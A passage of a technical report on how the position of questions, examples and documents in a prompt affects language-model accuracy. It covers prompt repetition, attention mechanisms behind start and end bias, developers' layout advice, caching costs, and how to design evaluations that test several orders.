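| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −14 | −14 | −22 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | 0 | −6 | −54 | −42 | −36 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −16 | −32 | −56 | −44 | −54 |
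| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | +2 | −36 | −40 | −50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −2 | −4 | −32 | −16 | −18 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −20 | −38 | −34 |

With solved problems as filler, MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8% at 64,000 tokens. With unsolved problems, the losses in the four newer models ranged from 16 to 56 points. (The paper's discussion gives 22 points as the smallest loss among the first five models at the two longer lengths, but its own table has losses of 14 and 20 points at 32,000 tokens.)

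Each problem is worth two points, so small differences in score may be due to chance. Moderate differences can also be unreliable. With unsolved filler at the longest length, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy in the middle position was 76% in one run and 90% in a second. The largest losses are too large to be due to chance, but they don't always grow with length. With the same kind of filler, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 76 points at 8,000 tokens, 20 at 32,000 and 94 at 64,000.

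The results with ordinary prose suggest that the middle position isn't the main cause of these losses. At 8,000 tokens, none of the first five models changed by more than 4 points. Three of them stayed within 4 points in longer prompts too, including MiMo-v2-Flash, which had lost 88 points among solved problems. The other two were Qwen2.5-7B, which lost about 30 points, and GLM-4.7-FlashX, which lost 14 at the longest length.

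The models seem to have been confused about which problem to solve. Across the first five models, 76% of the errors in the middle position matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% of the errors at the end. Some matches are coincidences, since many school maths problems have small whole numbers as answers, but coincidence should affect both positions.

With 8,000 tokens of solved problems as filler, every wrong answer Qwen2.5-7B gave in the middle position matched the answer to the last filler problem. The model was apparently repeating the last answer in the prompt, much as GPT-3 repeated late answers in the 2021 experiments. With unsolved filler of the same length, only 5% of its errors matched the answer to the last filler problem, although 57% matched the answer to one of the filler problems.

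Two further results fit this explanation. Putting the target problem in the middle twice, with no copy at the end, raised MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70% and Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% in short prompts with unsolved filler. The problem was still in the middle, but the repetition may have marked it as the one to solve. (It did nothing for Qwen2.5-7B among solved problems, which stayed at 4%.)

The researchers also tested multiple-choice science questions with other, unanswered science questions as filler. Even with the target question at the end, accuracy in the three models they tested was 28 to 46 points lower than with no filler, so putting the question last doesn't always prevent this confusion. The researchers acknowledge that what they call positional sensitivity may partly be interference from other questions. An 88-point drop is therefore better evidence that a prompt with several possible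 tasks should make clear which one the model has to do. It is a poor measure of how well a model reads the middle of a prompt.

### Sending the whole prompt twice

Whichever comes first, the question or the material, a left-to-right model processes it without the other. Leviathan and colleagues get around this by repeating the entire prompt:

```
passage, question, passage, question
```

When the model reaches the second copy of the passage, it can use the question from the first copy, and when it reaches the second copy of the question, it can use the whole passage. The passage's first sentence also appears again after its last, so the model can process every part of the prompt at least once with every other part available.

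In early 2025, the researchers tested repetition on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, with ten tests per model and prompts that asked for an answer without reasoning. Repetition gave significantly better results in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly worse results in none. At their lenient threshold (p < 0.1), chance alone would produce about seven significant differences, but these would be split between gains and losses.

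Two of the ten tests were new tasks designed to show the benefit. In one, the model must give the 25th name in a list of 50, and repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. All seven models gained strongly on both tasks. If all 14 of these results count among the 47 wins, repetition won 33 of the 56 comparisons on the standard tests, which is still strong.

Repeating the prompt improved results on multiple-choice tests more when the answer options came before the question. This fits the explanation, because in that order the model first processes the options before it has seen the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of a repeated one did not help, so the extra length alone did not cause the gains. Repetition did not make the answers longer, and it slowed responses only for the Claude models on very long requests.

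When the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt won 5 of 28 tests, lost 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning, which often starts by repeating parts of the prompt and so already gives the model a second copy of those parts.

Other evidence on this point is mixed. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi k2.5 restated the target problem in only 5 of 87 responses when it was in the middle of the prompt. Copying also doesn't always help. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 maths problems in 64,000-token prompts and measured how much of its reasoning consisted of strings from the prompt (the overlap rate). Accuracy was 55% to 64% when the overlap rate was below 0.4. At higher rates, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the reasoning nearly tripled in length,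 to more than 58,000 tokens. The same pattern appeared among problems that needed similar numbers of steps. But a model may copy more because it is already failing to find what it needs.

### Where full repetition hurts

Repeating a prompt doubles the memory the model needs for it and roughly quadruples the computation for attention. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats only the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict, since their information is least likely to be recoverable from the surrounding text. A small added network estimates which tokens these are while the model is still processing the prompt. The program then appends them after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens". The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, and the last column gives the results when 15% of the tokens are repeated.

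| Test | No repetition | Full repetition | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 79.8 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| MMLU | 62.5 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| MedQA | 47.5 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| SciQ | 90.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 27.8 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
| Average | 66.9 | 68.5 | 68.3 |

Full repetition had the highest average but lowered accuracy on MMLU by 2.2 points. The researchers used the full test set of about 14,000 questions, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Full repetition also lowered Gemma 4's MMLU score from 74.0% to 72.9%, while Llama 3.2's rose slightly. The record of no losses in 70 tests therefore doesn't hold for every model and task.

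Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may cause the harm. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, full repetition raised Qwen's score by 1.5 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.3 at 8,000, but made no difference at 16,000. Repeating only selected tokens raised the score by 0.9 points at 16,000, but this method requires training an added network separately for each model.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, tested repetition in models that answer questions about images. Prompts for these models usually put the image first and the question last. Reversing this order lowered average scores by 2.1 to 6.3 points in the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, possibly because the reversed order differs from the training format. Repeating both the image and the question raised the average score over 12 tests for all 12 models. The gains were modest, from 0.1 points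 for one Qwen model to 1.7 for GPT-5.4 mini, and some scores on individual tests fell.

These gains stayed about the same when the models could reason before answering, but the gains from repeating text alone shrank. Generated text can refer back to an image, but it can't make the model process the image again after the question. This may be only part of the explanation, because in some models a blank image between two copies of the question improved reasoning more than repeating the question alone. The blank image contained nothing to reread, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra positions as working space. The full stops added in the earlier experiment evidently didn't provide such space.

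### Question last or on both sides?

Full repetition puts the question before and after the second copy of the passage. Because it also repeats the passage, it can't show whether repeating the question alone would be enough. Leviathan and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment by Sagi Shaier in which repeating only the question brought no gain.

In direct comparisons, putting the question both before and after the material has seldom worked better than putting it only after. On the paper and meeting questions in *BAMBOO*, accuracy averaged 49.2% with the instructions in both places, about one percentage point lower than with them only at the end. In the image tests, scores were also lower when the question came both before and after the image than when it came only after.

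Ok and Lee tried a related fix for prompts that began with the question and options. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%. Putting the passage first raised it to 69.3%, so repeating the options achieved a little over half of that gain.

The results for maths problems were similar. When an 8,000-token prompt had one copy of the problem in the middle and another at the end, all nine models scored within 4 points of their accuracy with the end copy alone. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models tested did worse with both copies, by 10 and 12 points. The recovery therefore came from the copy at the end, and the earlier copy had no measurable benefit.

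Putting instructions both before and after the material is easier to justify when the best single position is unknown or when the model has to search a list. In the speaker-prediction task, this placement scored 13.8%, between the scores for instructions only at the start and only at the end. With the financial articles, it did about as well as instructions at the start and much better than instructions at the end. It helped most clearly in the identifier lookup that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023. In both list tasks, the model has to compare many similar items with one condition, so it helps to have the condition available while processing each item.

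## Why would a model favour the start or the end of a prompt?

Repeating a late label and making better use of a late passage seem to have different causes. Researchers trace the repetition mainly to attention heads that copy labels from the examples. Proposed explanations for why models make better use of material at the start or end involve the models' architecture, their training text and the tasks they learn.

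### Heads that copy labels

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again, the head raises the probability of "Potter". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked these heads to in-context learning. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that disabling 1% of heads, chosen for this behaviour, substantially lowered accuracy on few-shot prompts, while disabling random heads did much less harm.

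In the sentiment prompt from the first section, "Sentiment:" comes before every label, so a head that only matched this word would attend to all the earlier labels, right or wrong. To classify a review, a head also has to prefer labels that followed similar reviews. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found heads that do this. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads add the class of the preceding sentence to each label's representation. In the upper layers, about 90 heads compare these stored classes with the class of the test sentence and copy the labels that match. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, while keeping its label, reduced the correct answer's margin by 2.87 nats. Replacing it with a sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

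This kind of copying can explain majority label bias. A head's attention weights add to one, so a label that appears in more examples tends to get more total attention. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* tested this with the labels "foo" and "bar". Deleting one of two "foo" examples lowered the total attention to "foo" and raised the attention to "bar".

The same paper has the most direct test of whether copying causes recency bias. It identified 12 important attention heads in each of two models, Llama-7B and GPT-J, six for each label. Disabling the six for the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. These heads attended more to later labels, so the researchers removed the part of their attention scores that depended on position. This reduced the variation in accuracy across example orders by 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J, so that part explains only some of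 the order effect. The researchers suspect that much of the rest arises in earlier layers, where the end of the prompt may take in more from nearby examples than from distant ones.

In Qwen3-4B, the "brakes" roughly balanced the pull towards late labels when the prompt had twelve examples, but with six examples the model was biased against the most recent label. This could explain why Tan and colleagues found an "anti-recency bias" in Qwen2.5, though they used different models and tasks. It isn't clear how models acquire these brakes. The researchers expected further training on prompts with many examples to strengthen them, but it left them almost unchanged.

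Ordinary induction heads don't seem to cause a general preference for late tokens. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, 2026) gave models 500 random words followed by a repeat of the word from the middle of the list. Several models gave the highest probability to the word that had followed it the first time. Disabling 100 induction heads greatly reduced this effect, but the models' slight preference for words near the end of the list tended to grow. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes another kind of copying, which promotes the whole set of labels in the examples. This could explain why a model sticks to those labels, but not why it would prefer the last one.

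There is strong evidence that attention heads copy labels, and in a few small open models researchers have measured a bias in these heads towards labels near the end of the prompt. We can only infer that the same is true of GPT-3, because OpenAI never released its weights.

### More routes from the first token

A left-to-right model gives early tokens an advantage because more of the later tokens can use them. Consider a toy model with four tokens in which each token attends equally to itself and to every token before it. After one layer, the last token's representation contains a quarter of each token. In the second layer, the last token averages the four representations again, but these are now mixtures. The first consists entirely of token 1, the second is half token 1, the third is a third and the fourth is a quarter. The share of token 1 in the result is

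```
(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 25/48, or 52%
```

Token 4 appears only in its own mixture, so its share is (1/4)/4, or 6%. Information from token 1 can reach the end by four routes, one through each token, while information from token 4 has only one. A third layer would raise token 1's share to 72%.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this happens with unequal attention too. As layers are added, the share of the first token approaches 100% at every position, and the share of any other token j after t layers is at most

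```
C × (1 − (j − 1) × ε)^t
```

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The proof depends on softmax, which never gives any token an attention weight of exactly zero. Every later token therefore takes in a little of the first token at each layer, whereas the first token can attend only to itself and takes in nothing from the others. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it. If the first several tokens can all attend to one another, they share the influence.

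The theorem leaves out several parts of a real model and describes what happens as the number of layers grows without limit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that trained models retain information from more than the first token. Their result explains a bias towards the start, but not why so much information from the rest of the prompt is retained.

### Attention sinks

In many trained models, some heads put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so even when no token is relevant, the head must still put its weight on some token, and the first one is always available.

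*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* gives an example of an attention sink. When no label appeared twice in the prompt, one Qwen3-4B head put 91% of its attention on the first token and copied nothing. When labels did repeat, a signal in the model lowered the first token's score, and the copying heads shifted their attention to the labels. Deleting the first token's content in the copying layers lowered the margin by 0.33 nats when no label repeated, and by a negligible 0.03 nats when labels did. High attention to the start of a prompt can therefore mean that a head is idle, so it is poor evidence that the model makes good use of the text there.

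### What favours the end

Position encodings, which tell the model where tokens are, are one reason a model might favour the end of a prompt. ALiBi, a simple encoding, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. RoPE, which Llama and Qwen use, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are and tends to be weaker for distant tokens.

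The other pull comes from the residual path. Each layer adds the output of attention to a token's existing representation instead of replacing it, so each token carries part of its own information forward. The table shows each token's percentage share in the last token's final representation as these two features are added to the toy model one at a time.

| Toy model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
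|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention, one layer | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Equal attention, two layers | 52.1 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 6.3 |
| Attention halves with each step back, one layer | 6.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| Attention halves with each step back, two layers | 18.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Equal attention, two layers, half of each representation carried forward | 25.5 | 19.3 | 16.1 | 39.1 |

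Even when attention weakens with distance, the second layer nearly triples token 1's share, from 6.7% to 18.5%. Wu and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which each layer favours nearby tokens but stacking layers favours early ones. With a residual path, the shares form a U, with the lowest at token 3.

In this toy model, the residual path greatly helps token 4 but hardly helps token 3. In a real prompt, token 4 corresponds to the last token, such as the colon after "Answer". The path alone therefore doesn't explain why a model would answer better from the last of 20 passages when a question comes after them. Weakening over distance is a better candidate, because it favours everything near the end.

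### Tests of the structural theories

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combined these forces in one calculation. At each layer, a fraction λ of the information comes from attention and the rest from the residual path:

```
R = (1 − λ) × I + λ × A
```

Here A is the table of attention weights and I leaves every token unchanged. Multiplying R across all layers gives each input token's predicted influence on the last position. The researchers measured λ for each layer of ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They compared the prediction with how strongly small changes to each token affected the probability of the model's next word.

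The error is the average distance that influence would have to move for the predicted curve to match the measured one, as a share of the prompt's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, it was 0.62 without a residual path, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half and 0.09 with measured values of λ. Both curves were often U-shaped. In another test, the researchers strengthened or weakened attention relative to the residual path in six models. The theory correctly predicted whether influence at the start and end would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons.

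For the models with ALiBi, the calculation ignored the content of the text, so the close match is good evidence that architecture shapes influence. For RoPE models, the researchers couldn't separate content from position as cleanly. The values of λ also came from trained models, so training could still partly explain the shape.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, removed training from the comparison. With equal attention and no residual path, the influence of a token a fraction x of the way through a very long prompt after H layers is

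```
influence(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!
```

With one layer, this influence is the same at every position. With two layers, it is 4.6 at a point 1% of the way through the prompt, 0.69 in the middle and 0.11 at 90%. Adding the residual path creates a separate spike at the final token.

Equal attention is a reasonable assumption for an untrained network, because random weights don't systematically favour any token. Chowdhury measured influence in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and 2,048-token inputs, and found the predicted U-shape. The curve was almost the same with and without RoPE. Untrained GPT-2 models also had a U-shape. In a trained version of the Qwen2 model, the U was deeper, with the ratio between its highest and lowest points rising from about 100 to about 1,000. Training also added sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

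A U-shaped influence curve can therefore arise without training text or position encodings. RoPE may still matter in a trained model, because although rotating random vectors makes no difference on average, training can produce vectors for which it does. Chowdhury also calls the "lost in the middle" effect a structural inevitability. That goes further than the evidence, since, as Chowdhury warns, this kind of influence doesn't directly measure retrieval accuracy.

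*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* reports that in four models reading ten-word windows, recent positions grew steadily more important with depth, while the start had only slight importance, which faded after the early layers. Scrambling the words hardly changed the pattern, so it didn't come from sentence structure. These results need not contradict the theories above, because the method measures how much the model's prediction depends on the representation stored at each position in a given layer. By a late layer, information from the first word may already have moved to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Recent positions can then dominate the late layers even if early words strongly influenced the answer, so a position's importance within a layer and a word's influence on the answer have to be measured separately.

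### Training text and the demands of retrieval

Training could also teach a model that important information is at the beginning or the end of a prompt. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (An, Ma et al., 2024) points out that the next word in ordinary text usually depends more on nearby words than on distant ones. In later training, the system message, which strongly affects the response, usually comes first.

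To counter this, they trained Mistral-7B on about 1.4 million long-context questions whose answers depended on short segments placed at random in 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of text. They then tested it on finding sentences, Python functions and database entries in prompts of about 32,000 tokens. The average gap between positions fell from 56.2 to 13.9 points, and the average score rose from 47.3 to 85.9. Accuracy on MMLU, which uses short prompts, went from 59.3% to 59.2%.

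The training didn't change the architecture, so the architecture can't have made the original gap unavoidable. This doesn't prove that biased training text caused the gap, because training can also compensate for a tendency built into the architecture. Some of the improvement may also come from practice at finding information in long texts, wherever it appears.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained small models from random weights on lists of 64 words, which gave them more control over what the models learned. Some models had to recall the whole list in any order, and usually started from the beginning. Others had to recall only the last one to seven words before a cue, and did better on words nearer the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks had a U-shaped accuracy curve. Training the same architecture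 on different tasks can therefore produce different position effects.

A task that asks for recent words explains a preference for the end, but recalling a whole list gives no obvious reason to prefer the start. To see whether left-to-right processing was responsible, the researchers tested two other kinds of model. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, also preferred the start, but T5, whose encoder attends in both directions, was about equally likely to start recalling from any point in the list. Disrupting attention sinks had no effect on recalling the last few words, but it removed the preference for the start and lowered performance on whole lists, so in these models at least, sinks did more than absorb unused attention.

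Models that attend in both directions can still favour the start. In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) tested two encoder models that turn documents into embeddings for search. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles in many different orders, and whichever article came first had the most influence on the embedding. A left-to-right mask can't be the cause, since these encoders don't have one. The effect was weaker for English than for German, Italian, Korean or Hindi, which also suggests that the models learned it from data.

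### Correcting attention for position

If a model neglects the middle because attention to it is too low for reasons unrelated to content, correcting the attention should help. Hsieh and colleagues tried this in 2024. As Schuhmacher and colleagues describe the method, it moves a fixed dummy passage through all the positions in the prompt and records how much attention it receives at each. It then subtracts that amount from the attention to the real passage in the same position:

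```
corrected attention = attention to real passage − attention to dummy passage
```

The dummy passage serves the same purpose as "N/A" in contextual calibration. It has a similar weakness, because the correction assumes that the preference would be the same for any passage. The model then answers using the corrected attention. According to Chowdhury's account of the work, this significantly improved the use of information in the middle of the prompt, which is evidence that position-dependent attention causes some of the loss.

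Schuhmacher and colleagues adapted the idea to one of their encoders. They divided each document into blocks of 128 tokens and made the token that represents the whole document give every block equal attention. This gave later articles more influence on the embedding without further training.

A June 2026 test found a limit to such corrections. It builds on attention sorting, a method from Peysakhovich and Lerer. A program measures how much attention each document receives as the model starts to answer, moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and repeats the process. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether correcting the attention scores for position would make one round of sorting as good as five. An automated research system designed and ran the study. The prompts were about 28,000 tokens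 long, and each contained one relevant document. The table shows percent accuracy for two models based on Llama 2.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One round | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One round, corrected for position | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five rounds | 95.5 | 70.7 |

One round was enough for the first model, because it moved the relevant document almost to the end of the list. For the second model, which strongly favoured late documents, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five. Tang and colleagues chose the settings using the test questions, so even 37% may be too high.

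Position bias could still matter despite this result. The correction estimates the bias from the documents in the prompt that receive little attention, and that estimate may be poor. Moving a document may also change how the model represents it, and subtracting or dividing by a fixed amount for each position can't account for that change. The correction also affected only the sorting. The model still preferred late documents when it wrote its answer, and the sorting made use of that preference.

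### Why a structural tendency may not affect accuracy

Influence curves average over many texts, whereas answering a question requires finding one particular passage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that position alone gives a passage at the end five times as much attention as one in the middle. If the middle passage matches the question and this raises its attention score by 6 nats, its attention grows by a factor of about 400, to about 80 times that of an irrelevant passage at the end. The structural tendency remains, but it no longer determines which passage the model uses. It would matter more if the match were weaker or if the passage at the end also matched well.

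Other parts of a model can also cancel a tendency, as the brakes do in Qwen3-4B. And a model may have a preference that its accuracy doesn't show. In the experiments by Salvatore and colleagues, a model with the architecture of Llama 3.2 1B learned both recall tasks and recalled words from every part of the list almost perfectly, but it still tended to begin with words from the start or the end.

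## How should prompts and evaluations be arranged in view of this?

The developers of the main commercial models disagree about where to put the question or instructions in a long prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, which covers GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, recommends putting instructions both above and below long material, or only above it if they appear once. For prompts of 20,000 tokens or more, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting the documents near the top and the question, instructions and examples below them. This advice applies to all of Anthropic's current models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Google's *Long context* also recommends putting the question at the end "in most cases", especially when the prompt is long.

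### What the developers' advice is based on

OpenAI and Google place the question differently. OpenAI's sample prompt puts it above the documents, with only a request to think step by step below them. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* puts both the question and any specific instructions after the data. It also suggests opening the question with "Based on the entire document above", because the model can stop at the first relevant match when the information is in several places. Part of the disagreement could still be about words, since OpenAI writes about "instructions" and Google about the "query".

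None of these recommendations comes with a published experiment. OpenAI writes "we found" but gives no figures. The closest test is Anthropic's 2023 recall experiment, in which Anthropic varied the position of the passage containing the answer but not the position of the question. Anthropic still concluded from it that instructions belong at the end, reasoning that the model recalls nearby text best.

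Anthropic has also said that putting questions at the end can improve response quality "by up to 30% in tests". Willison (2024), in *Long context prompting tips*, quoted this figure from Anthropic's documentation in August 2024, and the Japanese version of the guide, Anthropic's *プロンプト作成のベストプラクティス*, still included it in July 2026. As of December 2026, the main text gives the advice without a number. The figure used to appear in a separate tip beside the main text, so its absence from the main text doesn't show that Anthropic has withdrawn it.

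The figure is hard to use because Anthropic doesn't define "response quality" or name the models and tasks. If quality means accuracy, a 30% improvement on a score of 60% could mean 78% or 90%, depending on whether it is relative or in percentage points. "Up to" describes only the best case, so the average improvement could be zero.

In controlled tests of question position, models mostly did better with the question at the end, with exceptions for tasks that check many items against one condition. The tests didn't include GPT-4.1, so OpenAI may be right about that model, but its advice may not carry over to later ones. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family and start from a fresh baseline instead of keeping every old instruction.

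### Order and cost

Cost is a separate reason to put the question last. A left-to-right model processes the opening of a prompt without using anything that follows, so a provider can store that work and reuse it for later requests with the same opening, which is called prompt caching. If something near the start changes, the model has to process everything after it again. OpenAI therefore recommends "static parts first, dynamic parts last", with anything specific to one user near the end.

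The savings can be large. Google puts the cost of a request to Gemini Flash with cached material at about a quarter of the standard cost, plus an hourly storage fee. Suppose a company asks 100 questions about a report of 50,000 tokens. Without caching, it pays for 5 million tokens of report. With the report first, it pays the full price once and a quarter of it 99 times:

```
50,000 + 99 × 12,500 = 1,287,500 tokens at the standard price
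```

That is a saving of about 74%, before storage fees and the cost of the questions and answers. If the question comes before the report, or both before and after it, every request begins differently and the company saves nothing. Instructions that never change can go in both places, because the copy before the report is the same in every request.

Caching can also conflict with advice about accuracy. A company that uses the same five solved examples to check different contracts saves money by putting the examples first, where they can be cached, but Anthropic's guide puts them below the document. The company would have to measure whether the cheaper order reduces accuracy.

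A reasonable starting layout for most long prompts is fixed instructions, then the documents, then any examples, then the question. If the task is to search a long list for items that meet a condition, also placing a copy of the condition above the list is worth testing. This layout is inferred from the experiments and the developers' advice, and no study has shown that it is best for current models.

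### When calibration is still possible

Contextual and batch calibration need the probabilities of the label words and a model that gives the label at a known point in its reply. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token. Users of a commercial interface have to check what it returns for their model. If it returns only the few most likely tokens, the probability of an unlikely label may be missing, and calibration can't then rescale it.

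Controlling where the label appears has become harder. Developers used to write the start of Claude's reply, for example "Sentiment:", so that the label had to come next. Anthropic ended this with its Claude 4.6 models, which return an error when a request ends with a partly written reply. For classification, Anthropic now recommends structured outputs or a tool with a fixed list of valid labels. Either can keep the answer within the list, but calibration also needs a probability.

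Reasoning before giving a label can also complicate calibration. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 always have thinking mode on, although they may answer easy questions directly. GPT-5.5 reasons at medium effort by default, but developers can turn reasoning off, and OpenAI lists classification among the uses for that setting. GPT-4.1 has no separate reasoning step. With GPT-4.1, or GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, the reply can start with the label, so calibration is possible if the interface returns the label's probability.

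If the model writes a chain of thought first, the probability it gives a label depends on that reasoning. Once it has written that a review is unfavourable, it may give "Negative" a probability of 99.9%, even if a bias in the prompt shaped the reasoning. To account for variation in the reasoning, one would have to run the same prompt repeatedly and count the answers. If 14 of 20 runs on "N/A" gave "Positive", the estimate would be 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Every real review would need repeated runs too.

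Labels alone can still reveal a bias. If a model answers Positive for 140 of 200 reviews and only 100 are favourable, at least 40 of its answers are wrong, but the labels don't show which ones. A possible workaround is to run each review with several orders of the examples and use the share of Positive answers as its score. The average share over a batch could then serve as the threshold, as in batch calibration. This extrapolates from the published method, which uses probabilities, and six orders would require six times as many model runs.

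Even when the model's output probabilities are available, contextual calibration has often performed poorly on instruction-tuned models, so it is worth comparing calibrated and uncalibrated answers on some labelled inputs before adopting it.

### Testing several orders

Google calls rigorous testing crucial, and OpenAI advises developers to build their own evaluations. The procedure below is one way to build one. It balances the order of materials and compares results in pairs, both of which are standard experimental practice. The sample sizes are a matter of judgement, and the results are invented.

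Suppose a developer wants to compare models X and Y on film reviews, using four examples in the prompt. Two of the examples should be positive and two negative, so that neither label is in the majority. The 24 possible orders fall into six label sequences, such as P P N N, with four orders each. Drawing one order at random from each sequence gives six prompts, three ending with a positive example and three with a negative one. A bias towards the last label then can't consistently favour one class. The table shows percent accuracy on the same balanced set of 200 reviews.

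| Label sequence | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| P P N N | 84 | 79 |
| P N P N | 86 | 85 |
| P N N P | 80 | 86 |
| N P P N | 87 | 84 |
| N P N P | 78 | 87 |
| N N P P | 65 | 83 |
| Mean | 80 | 84 |
| Standard deviation | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Worst | 65 | 79 |

A test that used only P P N N would put X ahead by 5 points, while one that used only N N P P would put Y ahead by 18. Each model scores higher with three of the six orders. Y's mean is 4 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points across the orders, so it could easily be due to which orders the developer drew. The difference in stability is more striking, and Y is the safer choice if the order will vary in use. If the developer can fix the order, X with N P P N did as well as Y at its best, but that score should be checked on new reviews because the best of six results is partly luck.

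Smaller order effects can reverse a ranking too. In *Order Matters*, accuracy varied between orders with a standard deviation of about 2 points on average. Suppose Y is 2 points better than X on average, and the accuracy of each model varies independently and normally with that standard deviation. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a leaderboard that uses one fixed order would put X ahead about 24% of the time, even with unlimited test questions. Independence is plausible, since Lu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the order rankings of two sizes of GPT-3.

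The worst score in the table is the worst of only six orders, and six random draws have a one in four chance of including the worst of all 24 possible orders. With short prompts, a developer can run all 24. But the choice of examples matters about as much as their order, so it is usually better to use some of the runs to test different examples. Five sets of examples with six orders each, on 200 reviews, take 6,000 requests per model. Reporting the spread within sets and between sets separately shows whether a better order or better examples would help more.

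Each multiple-choice question should likewise be run once with the correct answer in each position. With four options, the model from the earlier example, which can answer 60% of the questions and picks A for the rest, would average 70%. It would get only 60% of the questions right in all four positions, which is a better measure of what it can answer. If the prompt includes solved examples, their correct answers should also be spread evenly across the letters.

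### Comparing question-first with question-last

To test where the question belongs, an evaluation should run each item with the question before the documents and again with it after them, keeping the wording, documents and settings the same. It also helps to run the items without the relevant passage, because items that a model can answer without it make any effect of position look smaller. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Claude Instant answered 34% of four-option questions correctly when given an unrelated section, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

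Suppose 200 questions about 200 different documents give these invented results:

| | Question last: right | Question last: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question first: right | 138 | 8 |
| Question first: wrong | 22 | 32 |

Accuracy is 73% with the question first (146 of 200) and 80% with it last (160 of 200). Both orders got the same 138 items right and the same 32 wrong, so only the other 30 are evidence about which position is better. Of those, 22 were right only with the question last and 8 only with it first.

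If position made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, is

```
2 × P(22 or more heads in 30 tosses) = 0.016
```

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Treating the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions would give a p-value of about 0.10, because that ignores how often the answers agree. The improvement is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 points, so the true benefit could still be small.

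The same totals could come from much less consistent results. If 54 items were answered correctly only with the question last and 40 only with it first, accuracy would again be 80% and 73%, but the p-value would be about 0.18. Readers therefore need these two counts as well as the accuracies to judge the difference.

Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Running the question-last version twice shows how often this happens. If the two runs disagree on 25 of the 200 items, many of the 30 disagreements in the table are probably noise, and averaging several runs per item would give a clearer result.

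Testing more layouts raises the risk of a false positive. A developer who also tries putting the question both before and after the document has three pairs of layouts to compare. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, giving about 0.0167, so the result of 0.016 only just passes. The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the items are independent. If the 200 questions came from 20 documents, ten questions each, one confusing document could produce several of the disagreements. The developer should then use the document as the unit of analysis, for example by comparing the two layouts' average scores on each of the 20 documents.
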